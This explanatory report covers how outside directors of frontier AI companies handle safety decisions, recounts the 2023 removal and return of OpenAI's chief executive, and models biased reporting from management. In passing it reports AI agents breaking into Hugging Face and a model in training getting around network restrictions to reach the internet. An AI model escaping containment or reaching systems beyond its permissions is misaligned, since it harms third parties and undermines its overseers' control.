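# How independent directors of AI companies can make safety-critical decisions

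## Outside directors and the safety decisions that reach them

An outside director is a board member who does not work for the company. At companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, outside directors are among the last formal checks on a dangerous product. Depending on the company, they can delay a model's release, demand more safeguards first, or dismiss the chief executive who wants to release it. They serve part-time, and most of what they know about the model comes from people who work for that chief executive.

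Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, explains how company boards usually work in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a text carried by the Effective Altruism Forum: the board picks and oversees the leadership, above all the chief executive, and the leadership hires and manages everybody else. Directors answer to the shareholders, who normally elect them. Management, meaning the chief executive and the senior staff who report to the board, makes most of the company's decisions. The board makes a few decisions at meetings and otherwise checks whether management is making the rest well.

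An outside director doesn't work for the company, while an independent director also has no other tie to it that could compromise their judgment. The attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure in October 2025 on condition that independent directors make up a majority of its for-profit board. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group critical of the restructuring, they left that board to judge whether an outside interest disqualifies a member. Two recent appointees, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that OpenAI profiles on its website as customers. Both are outside directors, but their independence is arguable because a large customer may want the next model released soon.

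A director may also have past ties to the company. From 2017 to 2021, Paul Christiano led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. He later returned as a director of OpenAI's nonprofit parent. In *Paul Christiano joins OpenAI Foundation Board*, the board's chair, Bret Taylor, cited Christiano's technical judgment as a reason for the appointment. His history at OpenAI presumably makes him better at reading its safety evaluations and more likely to know the people who wrote them.

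The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit parent, controls the for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC, and appoints its directors. OpenAI Group, like Anthropic, is a public benefit corporation, a business whose charter names a public purpose that directors must weigh alongside profit. Not For Private Gain wrote in September 2026 that the two OpenAI boards had the same members except for Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, who sat only on the Foundation's. Kolter is a non-voting observer on the for-profit board. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reported that he may attend all of that board's meetings and see the information it gets about AI safety decisions.

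Boards also delegate work to committees of directors, which study one subject and either advise the full board or act for it. Kolter chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. The committee was less independent of management when OpenAI set it up in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board, because the chief executive, Sam Altman, was one of its four members (OpenAI, 2024). By September Altman had left the committee, and OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* described it as an independent oversight committee with authority to delay a launch.

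### Six decisions

Six kinds of decision matter most for safety: releasing a model, starting or pausing a large training run, using a model internally, disclosing an incident, changing the safety framework, and replacing the chief executive. All six can reach a board, but many cases never do. In June 2026 OpenAI staff traced suspicious activity by AI agents to one of the company's own tests and advised that stopping the test "was not required". Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the safety committee heard about it.

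Releasing a model involves the most paperwork. OpenAI's main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, is a published set of rules linking a model's measured capabilities to the safeguards it needs. Under these rules, staff write one report on what the model can do and another on the safeguards and the remaining risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group, whose members the leadership appoints for one-year terms, reads both and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, including how much risk to accept, and need not wait for the group. The board's committee has "visibility into processes" and can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. So on paper, an outside director usually has to judge whether they know enough to overturn the chief executive's decision, and it is harder to be confident of that than to judge a release directly.

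In practice the committee seems to get involved before launch. Kolter testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that it had twice formally asked for a delay, and that its requests for more data had also delayed other models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic needs advance approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without equity, if it justifies a release partly by arguing that the model adds little to existing risk.

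The decision-making rules in the *Preparedness Framework* set no minimum period for directors' review, so the launch date tends to determine how long they get. The people who prepare the reports can also change. OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team in August 2026 and divided the team's duties among other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written summary of news coverage.

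A release is only partly reversible. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot undo what users have already done with it. If the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), other people have permanent copies. Irreversibility also matters in OpenAI's own criteria, under which it tracks a dangerous capability only if the resulting harm would be, among other things, instantaneous or irremediable.

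Large training runs are different, because boards long had little to read about them. Research leaders plan these runs, and the *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development only for models at "Critical", its top level of capability. OpenAI's later paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argued for more: no frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) should continue without structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. The paper also called that standard aspirational.

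OpenAI has a control that halts the output of its research models within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's safety disclosures. No board can convene that quickly, so staff need authority to use the control, and directors can only decide afterwards whether to restart. A pause is easy to undo, but it delays work. OpenAI has complained that its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, while Anthropic put off pretraining new frontier models by six weeks, both according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Letting a run continue is riskier than pausing it, and the run continues if the board does nothing.

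The decision to use a model internally is probably the one most likely to escape directors' notice, because no launch event or waiting customer forces it onto an agenda. Yet employees may connect the model to the internet, the company's code and its internal systems. Management can revoke the model's access in minutes, but it can't recall a password the model has already sent somewhere. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review between the research stage and internal deployment. It says the review's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee, wording that doesn't commit the company to involving either group.

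Response teams and lawyers prepare the decisions about incidents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), a second rulebook published in May to meet Californian and European law, has staff sort and investigate incidents, then work out whether the law requires a report and by when. Its chapter on incidents assigns no task to the Safety and Security Committee. The legal deadline may not be the main difficulty. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and Hugging Face had by then publicly disclosed the break-in. Lawyers have a reason to wait, because a company can correct a late disclosure but not a premature one, while other possible victims have an interest in hearing early.

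Changes to the safety framework suit outside directors better than any other decision on the list. Directors usually have time to think, and an outsider can judge a rule more easily than a batch of test results. A change is also easy to reverse, at least in principle. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, any of several senior officials or the Safety Advisory Group may propose a change, the legal department runs the process, and management presents material updates to the board's committee "for oversight", not explicitly for approval. But a new rule settles many later release decisions in advance, and management can rewrite rules quickly. Anthropic (2026) lists four versions of its framework between 24 February and 26 May 2026. With the first, the company dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research, according to Semafor's *Anthropic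 eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

The remaining decision is whether to replace the chief executive. Nobody in management can openly prepare the case for this, so directors have to do it themselves, with their own lawyers if they have any, and finish while it is still secret. A board can formally reverse a dismissal, as OpenAI's did within days of removing Altman in 2023.

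### A part-time job and a six-week sequence

Most large companies' boards meet about once a quarter, with committee meetings and calls in between. Directors receive papers written by management before each meeting, and afterwards they return to their main jobs. AI companies follow the same pattern. When Helen Toner joined OpenAI's board, OpenAI (2021) introduced her as director of strategy at a Georgetown University research centre. The four members of OpenAI's safety committee in September 2024 were Kolter, who ran a university department; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. OpenAI said at the time that company leadership would brief them on the safety evaluations for major releases.

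These directors have little help with their work, though they are serious people and nothing suggests that they neglect it. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to support its oversight of the for-profit company, although it has hired people to give away money. The group is not neutral, and the Foundation could have oversight staff without any public record of them. OpenAI could say whether it does in one sentence of an annual report.

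Now consider what happened around a single family of models, OpenAI's Astra, in the late summer of 2026:

- On 18 August the company was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*, because Astra had come close to the Critical threshold for cyberattack capability. New monitoring added about 20% to computing costs, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported.
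- On 28 August it restarted its largest training run.
- On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it declared that Astra had crossed the threshold, the first of its models to do so. Release was to follow soon, and by Not For Private Gain's account the framework still did not spell out the safeguards for a model at that level.
- On 16 September it disclosed six more safety incidents and a new process for reporting such things internally, according to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*.
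- On 20 September a model in training got around its network restrictions and reached the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.
- On 28 September, with that stop still in force, it published its proposal for safety documentation during training.

The company later also held back the successor model, GPT‑6.1 Astra. The dates on the list span 41 days, and the events involved four of the six kinds of decision (the framework, a training run, a release and the disclosure of incidents). A board that met once a quarter could have missed all of it between two meetings. Boards can meet at short notice, and OpenAI has said that the safety committee is overseeing the investigation into the Hugging Face attack. But an emergency meeting doesn't give an outside director who works as a department head or chief executive the weeks of reading that the staff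 have already done. Directors mostly get a shorter packet, and management still chooses what goes into it.

Outside directors see only a small, selected part of the evidence, so they need to know how to decide well with it and when to leave the decision to others. If they always defer, their power to halt a release has no effect. If they insist on understanding everything first, they will block models for no good reason or, more likely, give up and approve them. The right approach probably differs across the six decisions, since an outsider is better able to judge a rule or a chief executive's honesty than a cyber evaluation. Besides management, directors can turn to outside evaluators, to the company's own specialists speaking without their bosses in the room, or to a regulator.

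## How OpenAI's board removed its chief executive in 2023 and was reversed

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, and five days later he was back in the job. This is the best-documented attempt by an AI company's directors to remove its head. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but it gave way after nearly all the staff, the company's biggest investor and one of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal supported his return.

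Most of the evidence comes from *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused its leaders of abandoning their charitable purpose. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director in 2023, gave a deposition (sworn testimony outside court) in October 2025. Long excerpts are public as the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. In May 2026 the jury watched recorded depositions by Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the outside directors, and by Mira Murati, the chief technology officer in 2023. Altman, Sutskever and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified in person. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so its verdict did not decide whether the board had been right.

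Nearly every witness had something at stake. Toner and McCauley were defending their own decision, and Altman was defending his job. Murati and Sutskever have both founded AI companies since leaving OpenAI. But *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reported that Sutskever put his remaining stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, so he had a financial interest in both OpenAI and his own company. Admissions that hurt the person making them probably deserve the most trust, and Sutskever made several.

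### What directors say Altman left out

In the autumn of 2023 the board had six members: three who worked for the company (Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president) and three who did not (Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo). According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that the nonprofit's control of the business could work only if the leadership kept the board informed.

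Former directors most often cite the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner testified that she learned of it from screenshots on Twitter. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reported from the courtroom that she wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, said the entire board had objected to not being told in advance. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him, so her account alone would be weak evidence, but it agrees with Toner's. In Altman's favour, OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free research preview, based on a type of model that developers could already use, so he may have misjudged how much the launch would matter rather than hidden it from the board.

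The OpenAI startup fund, which invested in young AI companies, is a clearer case. In a May 2024 podcast interview, not under oath, Toner said that Altman had never told the board he owned the fund, while he kept presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in the company (Fox Business, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was ousted last November*). Altman testified in court that he had held that position temporarily because he was the only executive without OpenAI equity and anyone else would have faced a tax problem. He also said he had never received money from the fund (Lopatto, 2026).

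Toner complained that Altman had not disclosed the position, and Altman replied that he had not profited from it. Both accounts can be true. A board needs the disclosure either way, since it can't judge whether a conflict of interest is harmless without knowing about it. Zilis had a similar worry about a deal OpenAI was considering with Helion, a nuclear energy company in which Altman and Brockman had both invested. Altman testified that he steps aside from such transactions. He also confirmed an indirect interest in OpenAI through the startup incubator Y Combinator, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

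The charge about safety reviews is more serious, but fewer details are public. Toner said in the podcast that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which left directors unable to tell how well those processes worked. Microsoft had also released a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. This was an internal panel, separate from the board of directors, that reviewed models before release. Rosie Campbell, a former employee who had worked on preparing for very advanced AI, testified that the model posed no great risk but that the company needed to set a strong precedent. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* counted the episode among the red flags behind the dismissal. Because Microsoft made the release, it counts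 against Altman only to the extent that he knew of it and kept it from the directors.

The last dispute concerned Toner's own seat. In October 2023 she published a paper that contained implied criticism of OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praise for its rival Anthropic. Altman told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board, but McCauley denied saying so. The dispute was minor compared with the safety of GPT-4, but the directors could check Altman's claim in one conversation, without technical knowledge, which may be why it did so much damage. Sutskever, who later voted with Toner, also testified that publishing the paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director and that at one point he had supported removing her.

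Courtroom notes in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Field and Lopatto, 2026) give the startup fund as the main reason for the dismissal. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Toner said there was no single cause, but a "pattern of behavior" in Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. A pattern is a reasonable ground for losing trust in someone, but it is hard to explain in public because each incident has an innocent reading and the directors had to persuade people to look at all of them together.

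### How the evidence reached three directors

Toner said the process began when Sutskever told her of his concerns about Altman. By then, Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He testified that he hadn't proposed it because it wasn't feasible while most of the board was "obviously friendly with Sam". Several directors had since left, so the timing depended at least partly on who was on the board. A critic could fairly say that Sutskever had reached his conclusion first and then waited until he had the votes.

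The outside directors then asked Sutskever for proof. He thought it was most likely D'Angelo who asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever put together a 52-page memo that opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He thought Altman should be dismissed. He sent the memo only to Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, in a self-deleting email, because he feared a leak and believed that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever also wrote a second memo, about Brockman.

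Most, and possibly all, of the screenshots came from Murati. Her complaints went back at least a year. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a trial exhibit dated 30 September 2022, in which she wrote that constant panic about projects and people was causing chaos, and that staff were under pressure to keep changing priorities. She apparently shared the document with Altman himself. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that when Murati was asked in her deposition whether by autumn 2023 she had found Altman candid and truthful with her, she paused for a long time and said "not always".

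In her most specific example, which concerned safety, Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go to the Deployment Safety Board. She checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined as general counsel, and found that his account differed from Altman's. She then sent the model through the review to be safe. Asked whether Altman had told her the truth, she said no (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*).

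Sutskever's memo had a section on what appears to be the same episode, and the model named in his deposition was GPT-4 Turbo. At trial, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked David Schizer to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo with no safety review at all. Schizer is a former dean of Columbia Law School, and Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour as an expert on nonprofit governance. If Murati was talking about the same model, her testimony contradicts Molo's assumption and supports a narrower claim, that Altman misdescribed a safety requirement to a senior colleague, who caught it. Schizer thought a board could not accept skipping a review even if the model turned out to be safe, and much the same applies to falsely saying that no review is needed. But a director who believed Molo's version would have thought the review system had failed, when in fact Murati had made it work.

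OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, spent much of the deposition on how little of the memo Sutskever had checked. He had written that Y Combinator pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He got this from Murati, who was passing on a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, and he never asked Lightcap about it. He had also written that the payments company Stripe had essentially fired Brockman, which Murati had told him too, and he did not check it with Brockman. When Eddy asked why he had not spoken to the people named in the memo, he said it had not occurred to him. He had fully believed Murati. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through review, and he had not asked Kwon.

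In the memo, Sutskever had suggested people the directors might talk to, including the researchers Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He did not know whether anyone had done so and remembered no discussion about it. Looking back, he called second-hand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation". He was right, but the directors largely failed to investigate further. Toner testified that they did not hear Altman's or Brockman's side, pull either man's personnel file, or ask Microsoft or any other investor or customer for their views. Sutskever thought the process "was rushed" because the board was inexperienced in board matters.

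The directors had some excuse for not checking the memo further. Each extra interview made it more likely that Altman would hear of the plan, which, according to Sutskever, would have ended it. They also had more than the memo to rely on, because they knew at first hand about the startup fund, the dispute over Toner's seat and Altman's silence about ChatGPT. Still, they could have checked more without revealing much. Murati had already gone to Kwon about the safety review, so one question to him would have tested the memo's most important safety claim. They could also have asked Altman for his reply on the last day, before the vote, when secrecy no longer mattered.

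### From the vote to the return

On 16 November, four of the six directors, Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever, signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. Neither of the other two directors knew. The four told Altman the next day. By his account, they said he had not been consistently candid and declined to explain further. He warned them that announcing his removal in a blog post would cause chaos, and they answered that it was too late to stop.

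In a short public statement, the directors wrote that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", that this had hindered their work, and that they no longer had confidence in him. They gave no example. They also removed Brockman from the board. He resigned from the company that day, as did Jakub Pachocki, a leading researcher. McCauley testified that the directors soon heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

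By Saturday 18 November the directors were looking for a solution that did not involve Altman. In a meeting with the board, executives said that OpenAI would be destroyed if he did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. As Sutskever remembered it, Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever agreed that this could be true in extreme circumstances, but he did not think the situation was that extreme. Taken literally, Toner's reply was defensible, because a charity set up to make AI safe does not have to keep its own company alive in every circumstance. But it was a terrible thing to tell people whose work and savings were in that company, at least without convincingly explaining what danger its destruction would prevent.

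That weekend the directors also spoke to Anthropic about a merger that would put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever did not know which side had approached the other first. He was very unhappy about the idea and recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. Toner described it as one option worth considering among several difficult ones. The board also discussed making Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI. The talks ended almost immediately because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

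On Sunday the board said publicly that it stood by its decision. Early that evening Altman and Murati began texting, and they exchanged 78 messages over 14 hours. The messages later became trial exhibits and are better evidence than anyone's memory of the weekend. Altman wrote that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree to a new configuration, and that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it didn't work. Around 2:30 on Monday morning he asked how things looked, and Murati answered that they looked very bad. The board wanted another chief executive in place that night. It chose Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video platform Twitch and an outsider to OpenAI. By then Murati, as interim chief executive, had rehired Altman, and she told him that D'Angelo knew.

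Nadella had offered every OpenAI employee a job under Altman at Microsoft. On Monday 20 November, three days after the dismissal, employees published a letter demanding that the board resign. The first signature was Murati's, and Sutskever, who had proposed the dismissal, signed the same day. Within days, more than 750 of roughly 770 employees had signed. They threatened to leave for the new Microsoft subsidiary. They complained about the process behind the dismissal and about the board replacing Murati within two days of appointing her.

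Many of them also had money at stake. OpenAI was in the middle of a tender offer, which would let employees sell some of their shares to investors at a price that reportedly valued the company at about $86 billion. If the company had collapsed, they would have lost the chance to sell.

The directors gave in, and Altman returned on 22 November. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter's board, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers took the third seat. Nadella testified that Microsoft had suggested 14 names for the new board. Only one of them, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, joined, and she did so later. Campbell, who was still at the company, worried that the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones.

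### Altman's answer and the WilmerHale review

Altman told the jury that he was an honest businessperson and "was not trying to deceive the board". He attributed the conflict to misunderstandings, which he said he felt bad about, and was unaware of some of the specific accusations. He spoke more harshly about the directors' conduct and called the dismissal a betrayal. He said he had been tempted to do research at Microsoft, where he could have made more money with less trouble, but came back to OpenAI for the mission and the people.

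Murati testified that Altman had misled and undermined her, but that her criticism was "completely management related" and she still wanted him to stay as chief executive. She had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). She thought the board had not followed a process that people could trust, and that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". These views are compatible, since a person can believe both that her boss lies to her and that the company will not survive his sudden removal.

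Toner judged Murati less kindly, testifying that she had been remarkably passive after the dismissal and had shown no interest in telling her team that her own conversations with the board had been a significant factor in it. Murati had said that she would not serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" the decision. Toner said that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind blew and "didn't realize that she was the wind". In Toner's view, legitimising the decision was largely up to Murati.

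After Altman's return, Taylor and Summers formed a special committee to investigate the removal and hired the law firm WilmerHale. The firm interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown of trust, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that they had acted quickly, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond, and had not expected the removal to destabilise the company.

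WilmerHale's findings partly supported both sides. The firm accepted that the loss of trust was real and that the board was entitled to act on it. Its finding about product safety is narrower than it sounds. As Toner and McCauley have since described it, the former directors' complaint was that they could not rely on what Altman told them, including about safety reviews. A board can have that problem even when every product on sale is safe, but it becomes a safety problem when the company has a dangerous model and the directors must rely on the same person's account of it.

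OpenAI published only the summary of WilmerHale's report, so outsiders cannot see what the firm concluded about any single allegation, such as the startup fund or the misstatement about the safety review. Zilis testified that her greatest worry about the affair was that the public never learned what really happened. Sutskever, whom the firm interviewed, had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, but said he was too far removed from the investigation to judge it. Even if both men were scrupulous, they owed their seats to the settlement that had brought Altman back, and they would have had to reopen it if they had found that he deserved dismissal. Publishing the full report would have been the obvious way to address the suspicion that this influenced them.

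Altman returned to the board in March 2024, after the review had finished. Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the delivery company Instacart, joined at the same time.

### Why the board gave way

People who studied or lived through the episode attribute the reversal to the board's thin public explanation, the lack of a prepared successor, the employees' shares, OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft, or the weakness of the evidence. All five may have contributed, but they lead to different predictions, and some can be tested against testimony from 2026.

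The board's thin explanation was probably not the main cause of its reversal, because the two executives who knew the most about its reasons did not stand by it. Murati had supplied much of the material, and on Monday morning she texted Altman that the directors had walked her through all their reasons, but she still signed the letter. Sutskever, who had written the memo, signed too, and later testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed. The thin explanation better accounts for how everyone else reacted. Nadella said that firing a chief executive is a big thing, and that when he could get no details he concluded the board was "amateur city". Most employees had a one-sentence charge from people they rarely saw, against a chief executive they knew. A few examples with dates might have made some of them hesitate, but would probably not have swayed 750 people while Murati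 and Sutskever were signing the letter.

The choice of successor mattered because the board was relying on Murati both as the new chief executive and as the best available witness for its decision. If the lack of a prepared successor was decisive, the board's position should have collapsed when she changed sides, and it appears to have done so. The directors named her on Thursday. By Sunday night she had rehired Altman, and they were replacing her with Shear, whom the staff did not know. They had considered handing the company to a competitor that weekend and evidently had no second candidate ready. Before the vote, they needed to know whether Murati would take the job, defend the dismissal to the staff and say publicly what she had told them in private. If she had refused, they could have waited or found someone else. But asking her was presumably hard, because she might have warned Altman.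 Even a willing successor would have faced Brockman's resignation and Microsoft's offer, so one might not have been enough.

Microsoft's role is the best supported of the five explanations. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and supplied its computing power. If this explanation is right, the board's position should have weakened once employees had a safe place to go, and the signatories did name Microsoft's new subsidiary in their threat. A threat by hundreds of people to resign is usually not credible, because most of them need a salary and AI researchers also need enormous amounts of computing power. Nadella offered both. He denied demanding Altman's reinstatement, and he may well not have used that word, but he didn't need to, because Microsoft would keep its partner if Altman returned and get the staff if he didn't. Altman's text that he and Nadella had rejected D'Angelo's proposal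 also suggests that Nadella was negotiating and not only trying to calm things down. McCauley said the board reversed course because the staff sided with Altman and Microsoft worked to restore the old order.

Microsoft could make one option unbearable for the directors, but it left most of the other decisions to others, and its list of candidates had almost no effect on the new board.

It is harder to judge how much the employees' shares mattered. If money drove the revolt, those with the most to sell should have signed first, and those with little should have signed late or not at all. Nobody has published figures that would show this. Nearly everyone signed, which fits greed, loyalty to Altman, fear of losing a job and peer pressure about equally well. The threat to leave for Microsoft fits a purely financial explanation slightly less well, because leaving would have put the value of everyone's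 OpenAI shares at risk. It makes sense if employees expected to win without leaving, or expected Microsoft to make up the loss. Sutskever, who had one of the largest stakes, said that he had not been worried about his own equity that Saturday. This is some evidence against the financial explanation, though few people would testify to the opposite. The safest conclusion is that, because of the pending sale, employees stood to lose money by siding with the board and risked little by signing. The directors should have expected this, but Sutskever had thought the employees would not "feel strongly either way".

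The weakness of the board's evidence is the least convincing explanation for the reversal. If it were the cause, people who knew the evidence should have changed sides because they stopped believing it. But Murati stood by her criticisms under oath in 2026. Sutskever regretted relying on second-hand knowledge, but when Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view about the safety review, he said no. The employees had never seen the memo, so its flaws could not have persuaded them. The poor checking probably hurt the board less directly. The directors had never asked Kwon about the safety review or Lightcap about Y Combinator, so they could not safely repeat those claims in public, where either man might have contradicted them the same day. They could have vouched for a few things themselves, such as the startup fund and what Altman had said about McCauley, but they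 published neither.

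## Why outside directors know less than staff, and when they should still decide

OpenAI's outside directors spent the autumn of 2023 trying to work out which of their colleagues to believe. They could see little of the company for themselves, which is normal for outside directors. Economists call this information asymmetry, which here means a lasting difference between what management and the board know about the same decision. It consists of three problems, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

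Some facts never reach the board. The suspicious agent activity that OpenAI staff traced to one of the company's own tests in June 2026 may be an example. If the safety committee didn't hear about it, its members would have had little reason to ask, because a packet with a missing item looks the same as a complete one. In an earlier case, Altman didn't tell the board about the ChatGPT launch beforehand.

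Other facts reach the board only after somebody has selected them. A board packet might say, truthfully, that a new model failed a test of whether it could break into a computer network, but omit that the testers gave it one attempt and two hours. A real attacker could let it try for weeks. The directors would get the wrong idea even though nobody had lied to them. People outside management's inner circle select facts too, as Sutskever did in his memo arguing for a dismissal.

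Directors also receive some facts in full but cannot interpret them, and more documents would not help much. For example, any director can understand OpenAI's 35-second control for halting its research models, but few could say whether it is fast enough. That depends on how much an AI agent could do in 35 seconds with the access it has.

These gaps can hide one another. A director who doesn't know how testers normally run a cyber evaluation won't notice that the packet leaves out the number of attempts. Nobody at the company knows some things, such as how a model will behave in an untested situation, and better communication between staff and board cannot remove that uncertainty.

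### What a biased adviser can credibly report

Economists have studied selective reporting more closely than the other two problems. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models advice from a better-informed person who wants something slightly different from what the decision-maker wants. The adviser can say anything without penalty, and nobody can check it. In an AI company, management would be the adviser, since it knows how risky a new model is, and the board would choose how cautious to be.

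In a simple numerical version, the risk is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The board picks a level of caution on the same scale and wants it to match the risk. Its loss is the square of the difference, so missing by 0.2 is four times as bad as missing by 0.1. Management wants the board to act as if the risk were lower by a fixed amount b. This amount is management's bias, and both sides know it. A manager can be biased without being dishonest, simply by believing that delay does more harm than the directors think.

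If b = 0.05 and the true risk is 0.50, management would like caution of 0.45. If the board took reported numbers at face value, management would report 0.45. But the board knows this and would add 0.05 back, so management would report 0.40, and so on, which means no exact number is credible. Broad categories can be credible, because management can then understate the risk only by reporting a lower category, which often reduces the board's caution more than management wants.

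For the categories to be credible, management must be indifferent at each boundary between the reports on either side of it. This makes every category wider than the next riskier one by 4b. At most N distinct reports are then possible, where N is the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)b is below 1. With b = 0.05, three reports give 0.6 and four give 1.2, so three is the limit. Their widths differ by 0.2 and add up to 1:

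- "Low risk" covers 0 to 0.53, and the board responds with caution of 0.27, the middle of the range.
- "Medium risk" covers 0.53 to 0.87, and the board responds with 0.70.
- "High risk" covers 0.87 to 1, and the board responds with 0.93.

Suppose management knows that the risk is 0.60 and so wants caution of 0.55. Honestly reporting "medium" would get it 0.70, which is 0.15 more than it wants, while falsely reporting "low" would get it 0.27, which is 0.28 less than it wants. Management therefore reports "medium", which is true but vague. Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the original proof that such categories exist and supplied a correct one.

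The risk categories are broadest when the news is good. A board that hears "low risk" learns only that the model is in the bottom 53%, which includes some models that are riskier than average. "High risk" covers a much narrower range, because management would never say it without cause. Directors should therefore give more weight to a warning from management than to a reassurance that is just as long and sounds just as confident.

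A larger bias makes the reports less informative. Once b reaches 0.25, the reports can't distinguish even two categories, so management says the same thing whatever the truth is and the board learns nothing.

### Letting management decide, within limits

If management's report is so vague, the board might do better to let management decide. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compared the two arrangements and concluded that the person in charge should delegate as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to their own uncertainty. A third arrangement is for the board to set a minimum level of caution in advance and let management choose anything above it. The economist Bengt Holmström analysed delegation within limits of this kind, and Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano later worked out which limits are best. The board's average losses, in the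 version with numbers, are:

| Rule | Loss at b = 0.05 | Loss at b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| The board decides after hearing management's report | 0.016 | 0.083 |
| Management decides | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| Management decides, above a preset minimum of caution | 0.0023 | 0.054 |

In the top row, the board picks the middle of the reported category and loses w²/12 on average, where w is the category's width. Weighting the three categories by how often they occur gives 0.016. At b = 0.3 the report is worthless, so the board always picks 0.5 and loses 1/12, or 0.083, on average.

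When management decides, it always chooses a level of caution that is b too low, so the board loses b². At b = 0.05, that is less than a sixth of what the board loses by deciding for itself based on management's report. This board does better to hand over the decision whenever the report contains any information at all. Handing over remains better up to a bias of about 0.29. Above that, the board does better to ignore management and pick the middle of the scale.

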